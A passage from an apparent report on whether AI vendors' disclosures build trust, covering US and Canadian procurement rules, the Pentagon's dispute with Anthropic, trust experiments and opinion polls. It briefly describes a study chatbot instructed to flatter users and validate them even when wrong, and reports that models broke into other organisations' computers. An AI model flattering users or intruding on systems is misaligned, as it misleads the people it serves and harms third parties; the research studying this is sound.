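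The right to test is of little use to an agency without enough staff to do the testing. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 150 hours of marking. One official working full time could barely finish that in the 30 days allowed for a major new version, and could not finish it in the 15 days allowed for a minor one. Automated marking would be faster, but it would need checking. An agency that hasn't prepared its questions before the new model arrives will use up much of the testing period writing them.

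The clause also covers vendors that depend on someone else's model. If the developer decides to withdraw the model, the vendor must tell its customer within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available. Zava cites a recent case in which Anthropic told developers on 30 September that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet on 30 November, 61 days later. A vendor that took the full five business days would leave its customer about 54 days, which is ample time, but only because Anthropic chose to give two months' notice.

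Subcontractors have to comply only if they handle government data, a change that Nvidia had argued for. The requirement would normally cover a developer that runs the model on its own servers, but it wouldn't cover one that only publishes a model for others to download, even though that developer may know more than anyone about how the model was trained.

*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the result but still worried about how it would work in practice. The clause is less than two months old, so there is no record yet of how often vendors report harmful changes or how many agencies run their own tests. The reports go to the government, so the public may never find out.

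### Canada asks the buyer

Canada's federal government requires the department buying an AI system to assess how it will be used, whereas the American rules mainly require information from the vendor about the product. Under the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using software to make or support administrative decisions. This questionnaire covers topics such as whom the decisions affect, how serious and lasting the effects could be, and where the data comes from. The answers place the system at one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as review by outside experts and having a person make the final decision. The department publishes the assessment. If it buys proprietary software, it must also keep the right to access and test that software.

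The same product can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. A chatbot that tells residents the price of a permit makes no decisions, so the directive would probably not apply to it. If a department used the same model to rank applicants for rent assistance, the directive would apply, and the system would probably be assigned one of the stricter levels. The developer's system card would be identical in both cases, and a vendor's FactSheet might not differ much.

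Canada still relies on self-assessment. The department fills in the questionnaire, and if it is keen to launch a system, it may describe the effects as minor to get a low score. It also depends on the vendor for some of the answers, especially about data. But residents can read the assessment and complain to a public body that answers to elected politicians, which gives them more influence than they would have over a software company's form. The right to test proprietary software is similar to GSA's, and is likewise of little use if nobody in the department knows how to do the testing.

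European law puts more of the burden on the seller. Kuehnert and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to produce technical documentation of their main design choices, but they consider it an open question whether a legal duty makes companies more forthcoming or more guarded.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most important government decision about an AI vendor in 2026 had little to do with vendor documents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive three days to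 accept such a term, and the company refused two days later.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The exclusion went well beyond a change of supplier because it also covered contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems.

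The courts have disagreed about the designation, partly because the government relied on two laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion under the other, a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The judges found, two to one, that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk. The firm reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

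On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises its main arguments. The company says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says the department did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required.

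The request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on. The exclusion stands for now, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

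### Control over use compared with disclosure

Anthropic's restrictions were written into its contracts, and the Pentagon objected because it understood them. The company hadn't hidden anything that mattered to this dispute, so a more detailed system card or a better score in the transparency index would have made no difference. In this purchase, at least, the government cared far more about what it could do with the model than about what the company had disclosed.

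The civilian rules take a similar but weaker position. M-26-04 requires agencies to request a vendor's acceptable use policy, but Wiley notes that GSA's clause overrides a vendor's policies and terms of service where they conflict with it. Agencies therefore collect the vendor's rules for information but follow their own contract. The clause also gives the government an unqualified right to suspend a model, while several of the vendor's duties to inform or assist require only reasonable or best efforts.

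A serious argument for putting control first is that an army planning operations around a model needs to know the model will still work the same way next month. Documents describe how a model behaved in past tests, but they can't rule out that its maker will alter it or refuse a particular use at a bad moment. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the Pentagon wasn't willing to be vulnerable to a company it couldn't control, however honest that company was.

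That would justify refusing to buy Claude, or demanding a fixed version that Anthropic couldn't change without permission. It is much less clear that it justifies labelling the company a supply chain risk, because most suppliers that keep updating their software could do the same kind of harm. If the California court was right that the government was retaliating for speech, then the designation shows how the administration treats a critic and is weak evidence of how governments choose software.

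Other parts of the government have kept buying from Anthropic. GSA expanded its own agreement with the company in late October, while the Pentagon's exclusion was in force. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that federal agencies can get 40% off Anthropic's usage prices with no minimum purchase. This suggests that control matters most when a vendor's limits affect work the buyer wants to do. An office that processes benefit claims has no use for autonomous weapons, so it loses nothing by accepting a ban on them and is probably more interested in price.

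The dispute is also one of the clearest cases so far of a vendor's stated policy changing a purchase. Anthropic said what it wouldn't allow, and a large customer believed it and left. In the five-step chain from disclosure to trust, every step up to the purchase worked. A vendor that had kept its terms vague and objected only when a particular operation came up might have kept the contract longer.

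Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disagreements with the department. If so, some may also write vaguer acceptable use policies, with phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" instead of a list of what they refuse to support. Agencies would still receive the document that M-26-04 tells them to request, but they would learn less from it about how the vendor will respond to customer requests it thinks are wrong.

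## Experiments on whether disclosure changes people's trust

Experiments can isolate the effect of disclosure on trust, which contracts and sales figures can't. Researchers tell one randomly chosen group more about an AI system than another group and compare how much each trusts it. Many experiments test explanations of a system's answers. Others test certificates, ratings and warnings, which are closer to what vendors publish.

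### Ninety studies of explanations

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies. They began with 1,305 papers from 2017 to 2024 and dropped those that didn't report the statistics they needed. They expressed each study's result as a correlation, which is 0 if explainability and trust are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. The average correlation was 0.204 under a fixed-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation is the same in every study, and 0.196 under a random-effects model, which allows it to vary.

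A correlation of 0.196 is small. It means that about 56% of people who got better-than-average explanations would have above-average trust, compared with 44% of those who got worse ones. Atf and Lewis call the link "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the scale they cite.

The results also differed widely between studies, and about 78% of that variation came from real differences rather than chance. Given the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.4. A company that adds explanations to its product therefore can't assume it will get the average effect.

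A correlation between explanations and trust doesn't show that explanations cause trust. Someone who already likes a system may rate it highly for both clarity and dependability. Atf and Lewis also say that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through methods such as interviews and observation, which don't easily produce a correlation.

The analysis bears only indirectly on vendors' documents because it concerns explanations, and it mainly covers older kinds of AI, such as decision trees and image classifiers. The result is still a warning for vendors. Explanations appear when someone uses a product and concern the answer in front of them. If they are only weakly linked to trust, a long document on a website may well have less effect on it.

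### When more information lowered trust

Biessmann, Teubner and Schmidt summarise an experiment for the Berlin School of Economics in *Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*. They asked 200 people to judge whether short texts were positive or negative, and paid them for each correct answer. An AI system offered its own judgement of each text. Some participants also saw the words that had most influenced the system, such as "wonderful", some saw its confidence score, some saw both and some saw neither.

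People who got more information followed the AI's suggestions significantly less often, and made more mistakes as a result. This was partly because the AI gave low confidence scores to many correct suggestions, and people who saw those scores rejected the suggestions.

If an AI is 65% confident that a text is positive, and its scores are accurate, a person who always follows it in such cases will be right about 65 times in 100, compared with 35 for always choosing the opposite. A low score is a reason to read the text carefully, but overruling the AI makes sense only if the reader is more than 65% sure of the opposite answer. Participants seem to have taken low confidence as a sign that the AI was probably wrong.

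The information didn't reliably help people catch the AI's mistakes either. They made up to six times as many errors by following wrong suggestions as by ignoring right ones. If a city's staff learn that a chatbot is right 90% of the time, they could mistakenly stop using it for questions that they answer correctly only 80% of the time.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence behind each claim when a language model answers questions about research papers. Each of 26 people used both this interface and a plain one. They trusted the model less when they could see the evidence, by 0.44 standard deviations, a medium-sized drop. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ.) But they relied on its answers about as much with either interface, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest change. The researchers suggest that participants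 may have become warier of the model while trusting the interface around it, which would be a version of the shift from trusting a vendor to trusting whoever checks it.

Other experiments have had the opposite result. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied software that suggests which settings to try next, and found that trust rose whether the explanation took the form of rules, pictures or plain language. With rules, the average trust score rose from 56.4 to 59.9, a little under half a standard deviation. People rated the software first without an explanation and then with one, so growing familiarity may account for part of the rise. BHT Berlin's *transparency in machine learning* reports that earlier work by two members of the team also found that transparency often raised trust and helped people work with AI.

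The content of the disclosure probably explains some of this disagreement. A list of rules suggests that the software has good reasons, whereas a low confidence score or a poorly supported claim gives people a reason for doubt. If so, whether transparency raises trust depends on what people learn from it.

### Certificates and ratings

No published experiment seems to have compared the purchases of buyers who read a real model card with those of buyers who didn't. The closest substitutes are experiments with certificates and simple ratings.

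de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with a fictional AI system called MyJob, which decides which job applicants get an interview. In the first, half of 128 people saw a label certifying MyJob as trustworthy, with a short explanation of what the label meant. On a seven-point scale, they rated its competence almost a full point higher than people who saw no label. They also rated its good will and integrity higher, and were more willing to use it.

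The second experiment, with 232 people, added a fuller label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The plain label raised competence ratings by 2.06 points and the fuller one by 2.63. The extra text included no test results or evidence about MyJob, so naming the principles was enough to increase trust. The first two experiments recruited people through social media and direct messages. The third used 846 people chosen to resemble the British population. In that experiment, the fuller label raised competence ratings by only about 0.8 points, and the effect was much the same for music recommendations as for job applications.

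In Baier's terms, it is odd for a certificate to make people think software means well. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, found a similar effect from a single word. They gave 478 people guidelines describing AI in cars as either "trustworthy" or "reliable". The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change what people thought the AI should do in particular situations, but it led them to see the AI as more benevolent.

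Certificates don't always increase trust. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an online bank's adviser invest any part of it. The first group got an AI adviser with no quality check. The second got an AI certified by TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars. The third got an AI with a mathematical proof that it would take customers' preferences into account, which is stronger evidence than any ordinary test. The fourth got a certified human adviser.

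| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no check | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| AI, proved | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof had a detectable effect on trust in the AI or on the sum invested. The amounts varied so much from person to person that the proof could have had any effect from lowering the average investment by about €3,000 to raising it by about €12,000, so a useful effect is still possible. The clearest difference was in how well people felt they understood the AI, which could be a problem because a one-paragraph description of a proof explains little about how an adviser picks investments.

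The wording may explain why this certificate failed and MyJob's succeeded. Tausch and colleagues told people that the TÜV certificate covered standards and processes and did not ensure that the AI worked correctly. People who saw the MyJob label were told that an expert panel had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Certificates may raise trust partly because people read too much into them. If so, describing their limits honestly would remove some of the effect. Tausch and colleagues cite older research on a seal for online shops that covered only business and security practices but led customers to expect better products. Buyers make the same mistake when they think a SOC 2 report covers a chatbot's answers.

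The issuer also seems to matter. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted mathematical verification, although seals for it were the ones they understood least. This suggests that many people judge a seal by its issuer, which is reasonable if the issuer has earned its reputation. If so, a start-up's certificate from an unknown auditor would probably do little to reassure the public.

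*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) mentions another possible explanation for the mixed results, a "tipping point" theory that labels help moderately trustworthy systems most and have little effect on very good or very bad ones. None of these experiments tested the theory directly.

### What people assume when there is no label

Unlike a certificate, a rating can show that a product did poorly. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label that rated their trustworthiness as high (green), intermediate (yellow) or low (red), and others had no label. People trusted green products more than yellow ones and yellow ones more than red. They were also more willing to use products with better ratings and would pay more for them. Advertising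 slogans made no difference to trust.

Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random. Participants knew that the rating was meant to reflect seven European criteria, but not how the products were scored or what they had to do to earn a green light, so the colour alone produced the effect. The effect may be larger than it would be in a shop, because each person saw all the colours in turn and could easily guess what the experiment was about.

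People rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow light. A vendor expecting a red light would therefore do better to refuse a rating, just as hiding bad news benefited players in the laboratory game by Jin and colleagues.

The third MyJob experiment suggests a remedy. Its participants read an explicit statement that an uncertified system "has not received a certification label". Those who also rated a certified system trusted the uncertified one less than people who had seen no certified system did. Buyers may be more suspicious of a gap when someone points it out and they can compare the product with a better one.

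These results also complicate the claim in Czernietzki, Westmattelmann and Schewe (2024), *Sufficient vs. Necessary*, that trust in AI is impossible without certain minimum levels of transparency. Pfeuffer's participants knew almost nothing about the unlabelled products, yet rated their trust in them at about 2.5 out of 5. That modest level of trust may be enough for someone to try a free chatbot. A minimum transparency requirement seems more plausible for purchases that could seriously harm the buyer.

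### What it costs to admit a flaw

A good system card includes bad news, so a vendor wants to know whether candour will lose it customers. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this question, which tested warnings about a flaw that the system really had. The researchers recruited people who had been in a personal dispute, such as one over excluding someone, and had them discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot had been instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, whatever it was. This kind of flattery is called sycophancy.

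The 2,610 participants were in four groups and all used the same chatbot. The first group saw no warning. The second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the fourth group's also said that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The banners stayed on screen throughout the conversation.

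Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The warnings about flattery lowered trust slightly. The shorter one reduced trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.18 standard deviations and in its performance by 0.11. The larger effect means that a random person who saw no warning would rate the chatbot's moral qualities higher than a random person who saw the shorter warning about 55% of the time. People who saw the warnings also said they were less likely to use the chatbot again.

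But after the conversation, people who saw a warning felt about as sure that they had been in the right, and were about as willing to apologise or make amends, as people who saw none. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give "a false sense of protection". One explanation they offer is that the warnings didn't make people feel any less understood by the chatbot. Another is that people accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them.

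The contrast between trust and influence is less firm than the paper's title implies. The warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. These effects are nearly the same size, though only the first was statistically significant. The data are also consistent with a fall of up to 0.2 in people's belief that they were right, which exceeds the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The warnings may therefore have weakened this belief a little, but a large effect is very unlikely.

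For a vendor, this is a small disadvantage with no sign of a benefit. But the experiment measured trust in the chatbot rather than in the company behind it. The banner didn't come from a named vendor, and participants couldn't compare the chatbot with a rival whose maker had said nothing. A buyer might think less of a product after reading about a flaw but more of the company for reporting it, much as the official in the GovAI study appreciated a vendor's imperfect answers. An experiment could test this by having people discover the same flaw themselves, after the vendor had either disclosed it or said nothing.

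### Choosing between systems with known error rates

Trust ratings don't show what people would give up for a more open product. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, came closer by making people choose. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of AI hiring systems and asked which one they would rather face. Each system had a randomly chosen error rate, meaning the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected, and a random mix of other features. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a system's chance of being chosen:

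| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human will review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| The system has an independent bias audit | 6.8 |

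The audit, the feature most like third-party assurance, had the smallest effect, about a quarter of that of the fall in errors. People were told only that an audit was available, so they were again valuing a check without knowing what it had found. They also didn't value the audit more as the error rate rose. That may be sensible, since a bias audit looks at differences between groups and doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes overall.

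The error rates show how much a vendor can lose by publishing an unflattering number. Every system in the experiment disclosed its rate, so there was no comparison with a vendor that published nothing. But suppose people assume that such a vendor's system wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, the middle value in the experiment, much as Pfeuffer's participants rated unlabelled products as average. A vendor with a 10% rate would then gain about 14 points by publishing it, and one with a 30% rate would lose about 14.

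But employers choose the hiring system, not job seekers, and they may care more about speed than about wrongful rejections, which mostly harm applicants. Applicants' preferences affect an employer's choice only if enough of them refuse to apply, or if a law gives them rights.

### More trust or better trust

Most of these experiments ask whether trust went up or down, which doesn't show whether it became better founded. Suppose that one vendor sells a good chatbot and another sells a bad one, and that 100 buyers look at each. Before either vendor publishes anything, 50 of the 100 trust each product. Each cell below shows how many buyers trust a product after both vendors publish the same kind of document:

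| | Glossy safety report | Plain results from a shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 60 | 60 |
| Bad chatbot | 80 | 10 |

The glossy reports raise the number of buyers who trust a chatbot from 100 to 140. But the number who judge correctly falls from 100 to 80, made up of 60 who trust the good chatbot and 20 who doubt the bad one. The bad vendor gains more trust because it spends less on testing and puts the savings into a better report. The plain results lower the number who trust a chatbot from 100 to 70, but raise the number who judge correctly from 100 to 150.

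The good vendor gains ten buyers in both cases, so it can't tell from its own sales whether the market has become better informed. In a survey that measured only total trust, the glossy reports would rank first.

Under Jacovi and colleagues' test, trust is warranted if people would trust a worse product less. The rows in this example show that the good chatbot has 50 more trusting buyers than the bad one after the plain results, but 20 fewer after the glossy reports.

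Few of the experiments let us compare people's trust with the real quality of the system. MyJob, FinBot and the smart fridges don't exist, so we can't tell whether a label that raised trust in MyJob was accurate or misleading. In the Berlin experiment each text had a right answer, so the researchers could see that people's reliance on the AI had become less justified. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately gave their chatbot flaws, so people were right to trust it less after seeing the warning. But they didn't test the same warning on a chatbot that gave balanced advice. If trust had fallen by the same amount there, the warning would only have made people more suspicious of chatbots in general.

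### From the laboratory to a purchase

The experiments can't show whether people read safety documents, because researchers make sure that participants see the material. Pfeuffer displayed each product and label for four seconds before any questions appeared, and replaced people who failed the attention checks. In the first MyJob experiment, de Almeida and colleagues excluded 38 of 166 people, nearly a quarter, for failing a check on whether they were reading the questions in a short survey. If a label raises trust by one point among people who notice it, but only one customer in ten notices it, the average effect is a tenth of a point.

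Imaginary stakes could distort the results in either direction. People may invest an imaginary inheritance more freely than real money, or may not bother to think about a certificate that they would study closely if their savings were at risk. The trust ratings had some meaning, because people who trusted their adviser more also invested more, with a correlation of 0.46. But that correlation compares trusting people with wary ones, so it doesn't show that a document which raises a wary person's trust will make that person invest like a trusting one.

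Real buyers also have other evidence. At the end of their experiment, Tausch and colleagues told half of the participants that the adviser had earned 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. This affected trust far more than the certificate or the proof had. Executives at large companies likewise seem to have grown comfortable with AI developers mainly by using the developers' products.

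Professional buyers might respond more strongly to disclosure than the public in some cases. A bank's security reviewer has to record a reason for approving a vendor, knows what a SOC 2 report covers and may be able to stop a purchase. Zerilli and colleagues urge researchers to pay more attention to whether their experiments resemble the settings where people use AI. None of the experiments on labels and warnings involved a purchasing team deciding how to spend its employer's money, so their results are a better guide to how a person chooses an app than to how a city chooses a supplier.

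The GovAI Coalition's registry would be a good place for a more realistic test. Researchers could ask vendors for a standard set of test results, show them to a random half of the agencies that visit the registry, and track which products all the agencies shortlist and buy. They could also run each product on the same 200 questions to see whether the agencies that saw the results chose better products.

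## What the public believes about AI companies and how it chooses products

The experiments measured how people reacted to a label or warning within minutes of seeing it. Outside the laboratory, people form opinions of AI companies over months, by using the products and following the news. Several pollsters asked Americans about AI companies in autumn 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

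### Distrust, fear and support for outside checks

A person can distrust the people who run AI companies without fearing the technology, and can want outside checks without feeling either distrust or fear. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers all three attitudes, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes the poll's sample. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll on companies' conduct. The AP-NORC poll covered the pace of development (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*) and what the government should prioritise (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

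| Poll (2026) | Adults asked | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 (±3.5 points) | Trust in "the leaders of AI companies" | 74% had "not so much" or none |
| Quinnipiac | As above | Whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac | As above | Requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% in favour, 9% against |
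| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | 1,277 (±3 points) | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried that they haven't |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 (±2.9 points) | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% thought it too fast |
| AP-NORC | As above | Keeping AI under human control as a government priority | About 80% called it extremely or very important |

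In the Quinnipiac poll, at least 60% of Americans must both distrust the leaders and want independent standards. But at least 10% must have some trust in the leaders and still want the standards, since about 24% had at least some trust and only 14% didn't support the standards.

Party differences also suggest that people support human control of AI partly for reasons other than distrust of AI companies. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to trust most of these companies, and Axios (2026) reports that the gap between the parties in OpenAI's reputation score grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 this year. Yet Labow found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI. If distrust were the only reason, we would expect much more support among Democrats.

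People are less sure who should do the checking. Most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, but 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither political party to handle AI well. Quinnipiac's question, as worded in its release, doesn't specify who would set the standards. The day before that release, President Trump had announced that AI companies would adopt voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments. Voluntary measures are weaker than the requirement that 86% supported.

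### How much the wording matters

Distrusting the industry's leaders is different from distrusting each company. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling firm Morning Consult, found that in March and April 32% of Americans trusted OpenAI to do the right thing and 23% did not. Another 44% had no opinion about OpenAI, and 73% had none about Anthropic. Morning Consult offered "Don't know / No opinion" as an answer, while nearly everyone in the Quinnipiac poll gave a view. Someone who knows almost nothing about AI companies may well say "not so much" when asked how far they trust the people in charge. The summer's break-ins may also have lowered trust between the two polls.

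Pollsters also mean different things by trust. A November YouGov question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), asked people to judge the leaders of major AI companies. Someone might rate those leaders as fairly trustworthy and still not want to depend on them for something as serious as human survival. Willingness to depend on someone is closer to what Mayer and colleagues meant by trust.

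Answers about fear are just as sensitive to wording. In a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults on 6 May, only 20% agreed there was "a real risk" that AI companies' products would end human civilisation, compared with the 73% in September who were concerned about human survival. People can be "somewhat concerned", as 35% were in September, about something they think unlikely, though some may also have become more worried over the summer.

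The May survey also came closest to measuring views on vendor transparency. Only 13% agreed that AI companies are "upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products", while 33% agreed that they dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns. More than half must have agreed with neither statement. No more than 31% agreed with any favourable statement about the companies, so the 13% partly reflects a general reluctance to praise them.

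There is no sign that Anthropic's fuller disclosure has made its chief executive more popular than his rivals. In a CNBC poll of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, 69% said they didn't trust OpenAI's Sam Altman to act responsibly on AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). More than two-thirds also distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei (Common Dreams, 2026). Many of them had probably never heard of Amodei, though, so they couldn't have given him credit for the disclosure.

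### Why trust differs between countries

Americans are more suspicious than people in most other countries. Laughlin compares net trust in ChatGPT, the share who trust it minus the share who don't, in 28 countries. The score was 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 56 in Brazil and 47 in South Korea, but only 22 in Germany, 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Net trust rose in 12 of 15 countries over the year to April 2026 and fell in the United States, Canada and Australia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar trend in an international Ipsos survey, where the share who thought AI products did more good than harm rose from 55% to 59%.

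Vendors' documents can't explain much of the difference in trust between countries, because OpenAI publishes the same system cards for everyone. The cards are in English, and the English-speaking countries, where most people could read them, are among the least trusting.

Laughlin stresses that distrust is concentrated in the English-speaking world, but Sweden and the Netherlands both scored about 10, lower than the United States. Neither wealth nor age fully explains the pattern. Saudi Arabia is wealthy but scored 55. Older people are less trusting in most countries, but among people under 30 the score was still 81 in Nigeria and 2 in Canada.

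Different expectations of AI are a more plausible explanation. A young Nigerian may see ChatGPT as cheap access to advice that is otherwise hard to get, while a Canadian office worker may see it as a threat to a good job. Some of the gap may also come from the surveys. People in some countries give favourable answers more readily, and a survey that mostly reaches city-dwellers with internet access will miss many people with the least reason to like AI.

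The British figures also suggest that people judge AI products separately from the companies that make them. More Britons trust ChatGPT than distrust it, but YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most have negative opinions of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, puts the share with negative opinions of AI firms at three in five.

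### Which assistants users trust

In June 2026, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Zou works for Profound, a marketing-software company.

People who join such a website may differ from other AI users, so Zou weighted the answers. To estimate the number of AI users in each age and education group, Zou multiplied the number of adults in the group, from census data, by the share of them who use AI, from Pew surveys. If a group makes up 10% of AI users but only 5% of the sample, each member's answers count twice. Weighting changed the results very little. For example, it lowered the share who mainly used ChatGPT from 59.6% to 58.2%. But it can't correct for differences that nobody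 measured, and people who fill in online surveys for money are probably more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education.

Zou asked people to rank the platforms they trusted most. Of the 592 who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher, and of the 535 who ranked both Claude and Gemini, 66% did. ChatGPT beat Gemini by 60% to 40%. Given the sample sizes, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But the Claude comparisons exclude anyone who trusted Claude too little to rank it. Rankings also show only relative trust, and only 35% to 37% of each major platform's users expressed trust in AI generally.

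Trust rankings also didn't determine which product people used most. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users, ChatGPT for 58% and Gemini for 25%.

### Does use create trust?

Among people who used Claude, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 41% of those who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou concludes that Claude earns trust through use rather than reputation. ChatGPT had a smaller gap of 24 points, with about 78% of users and 54% of non-users ranking it in their top three. The two platforms had similar figures among users, so Claude's gap was larger because fewer of its non-users ranked it that highly.

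The gap could also exist if using Claude had no effect on trust at all. Suppose 1,000 people have heard of Claude, and 560 of them would rank it in their top three before trying it. If 58% of those 560 start using it, and 23% of the other 440 do, the result is:

| | Use Claude | Don't use Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Rank it in their top three | 325 | 235 |
| Don't | 101 | 339 |
| Share who rank it in their top three | 76% | 41% |

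This example reproduces Zou's figures without anyone changing their mind. It assumes only that people who trust Claude are about two and a half times as likely to start using it, which is believable for a product that many people have to seek out. People who tried Claude, disliked it and stopped using it would widen the gap further, because they would count as non-users.

Zou acknowledges that a single survey can't separate these explanations. An experiment could separate them by giving a random half of non-users free access to Claude for three months, then asking everyone to rank the platforms again.

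Greater use of AI doesn't reliably raise trust in the companies that make it. In Japan, use of ChatGPT and Gemini and trust in them rose together over the year to April. In the United States, the share of adults using chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, according to Laughlin, but average net trust in ten leading AI brands fell from 12.1 in October 2025 to 8.5 six months later. The new users may not be the people who lost trust, though, so experience could still be making individual users more trusting.

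### How much people would pay for privacy

Zou also estimated how much people would pay for companies' promises about data. Each person made six choices, each time picking one of two imaginary subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price and in whether staff reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

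Zou analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a model that gives each plan a score, *V*, by adding up the effects of its price and features. The chance that a person who chooses one of the plans picks plan A over plan B is then

e^(V_A) ÷ (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B)).

Two plans with the same score each have a 50% chance of being chosen. Human review and a higher price both lower a plan's score, so dividing the effect of human review by the effect of one extra dollar gives the price difference that would offset it. Removing human review raised a plan's chance of being chosen by 11.6 percentage points, and each extra dollar a month lowered it by just over one point, so privacy from human readers was worth $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97.

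The first figure rose from $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. This makes sense because people have more to lose if a stranger reads about something sensitive, such as an illness.

These amounts are probably too high because nobody had to pay them. Only 18% of users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, though more than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations. The calculation also left out cases where people chose neither plan, so it describes only people who would pick a plan at the prices shown.

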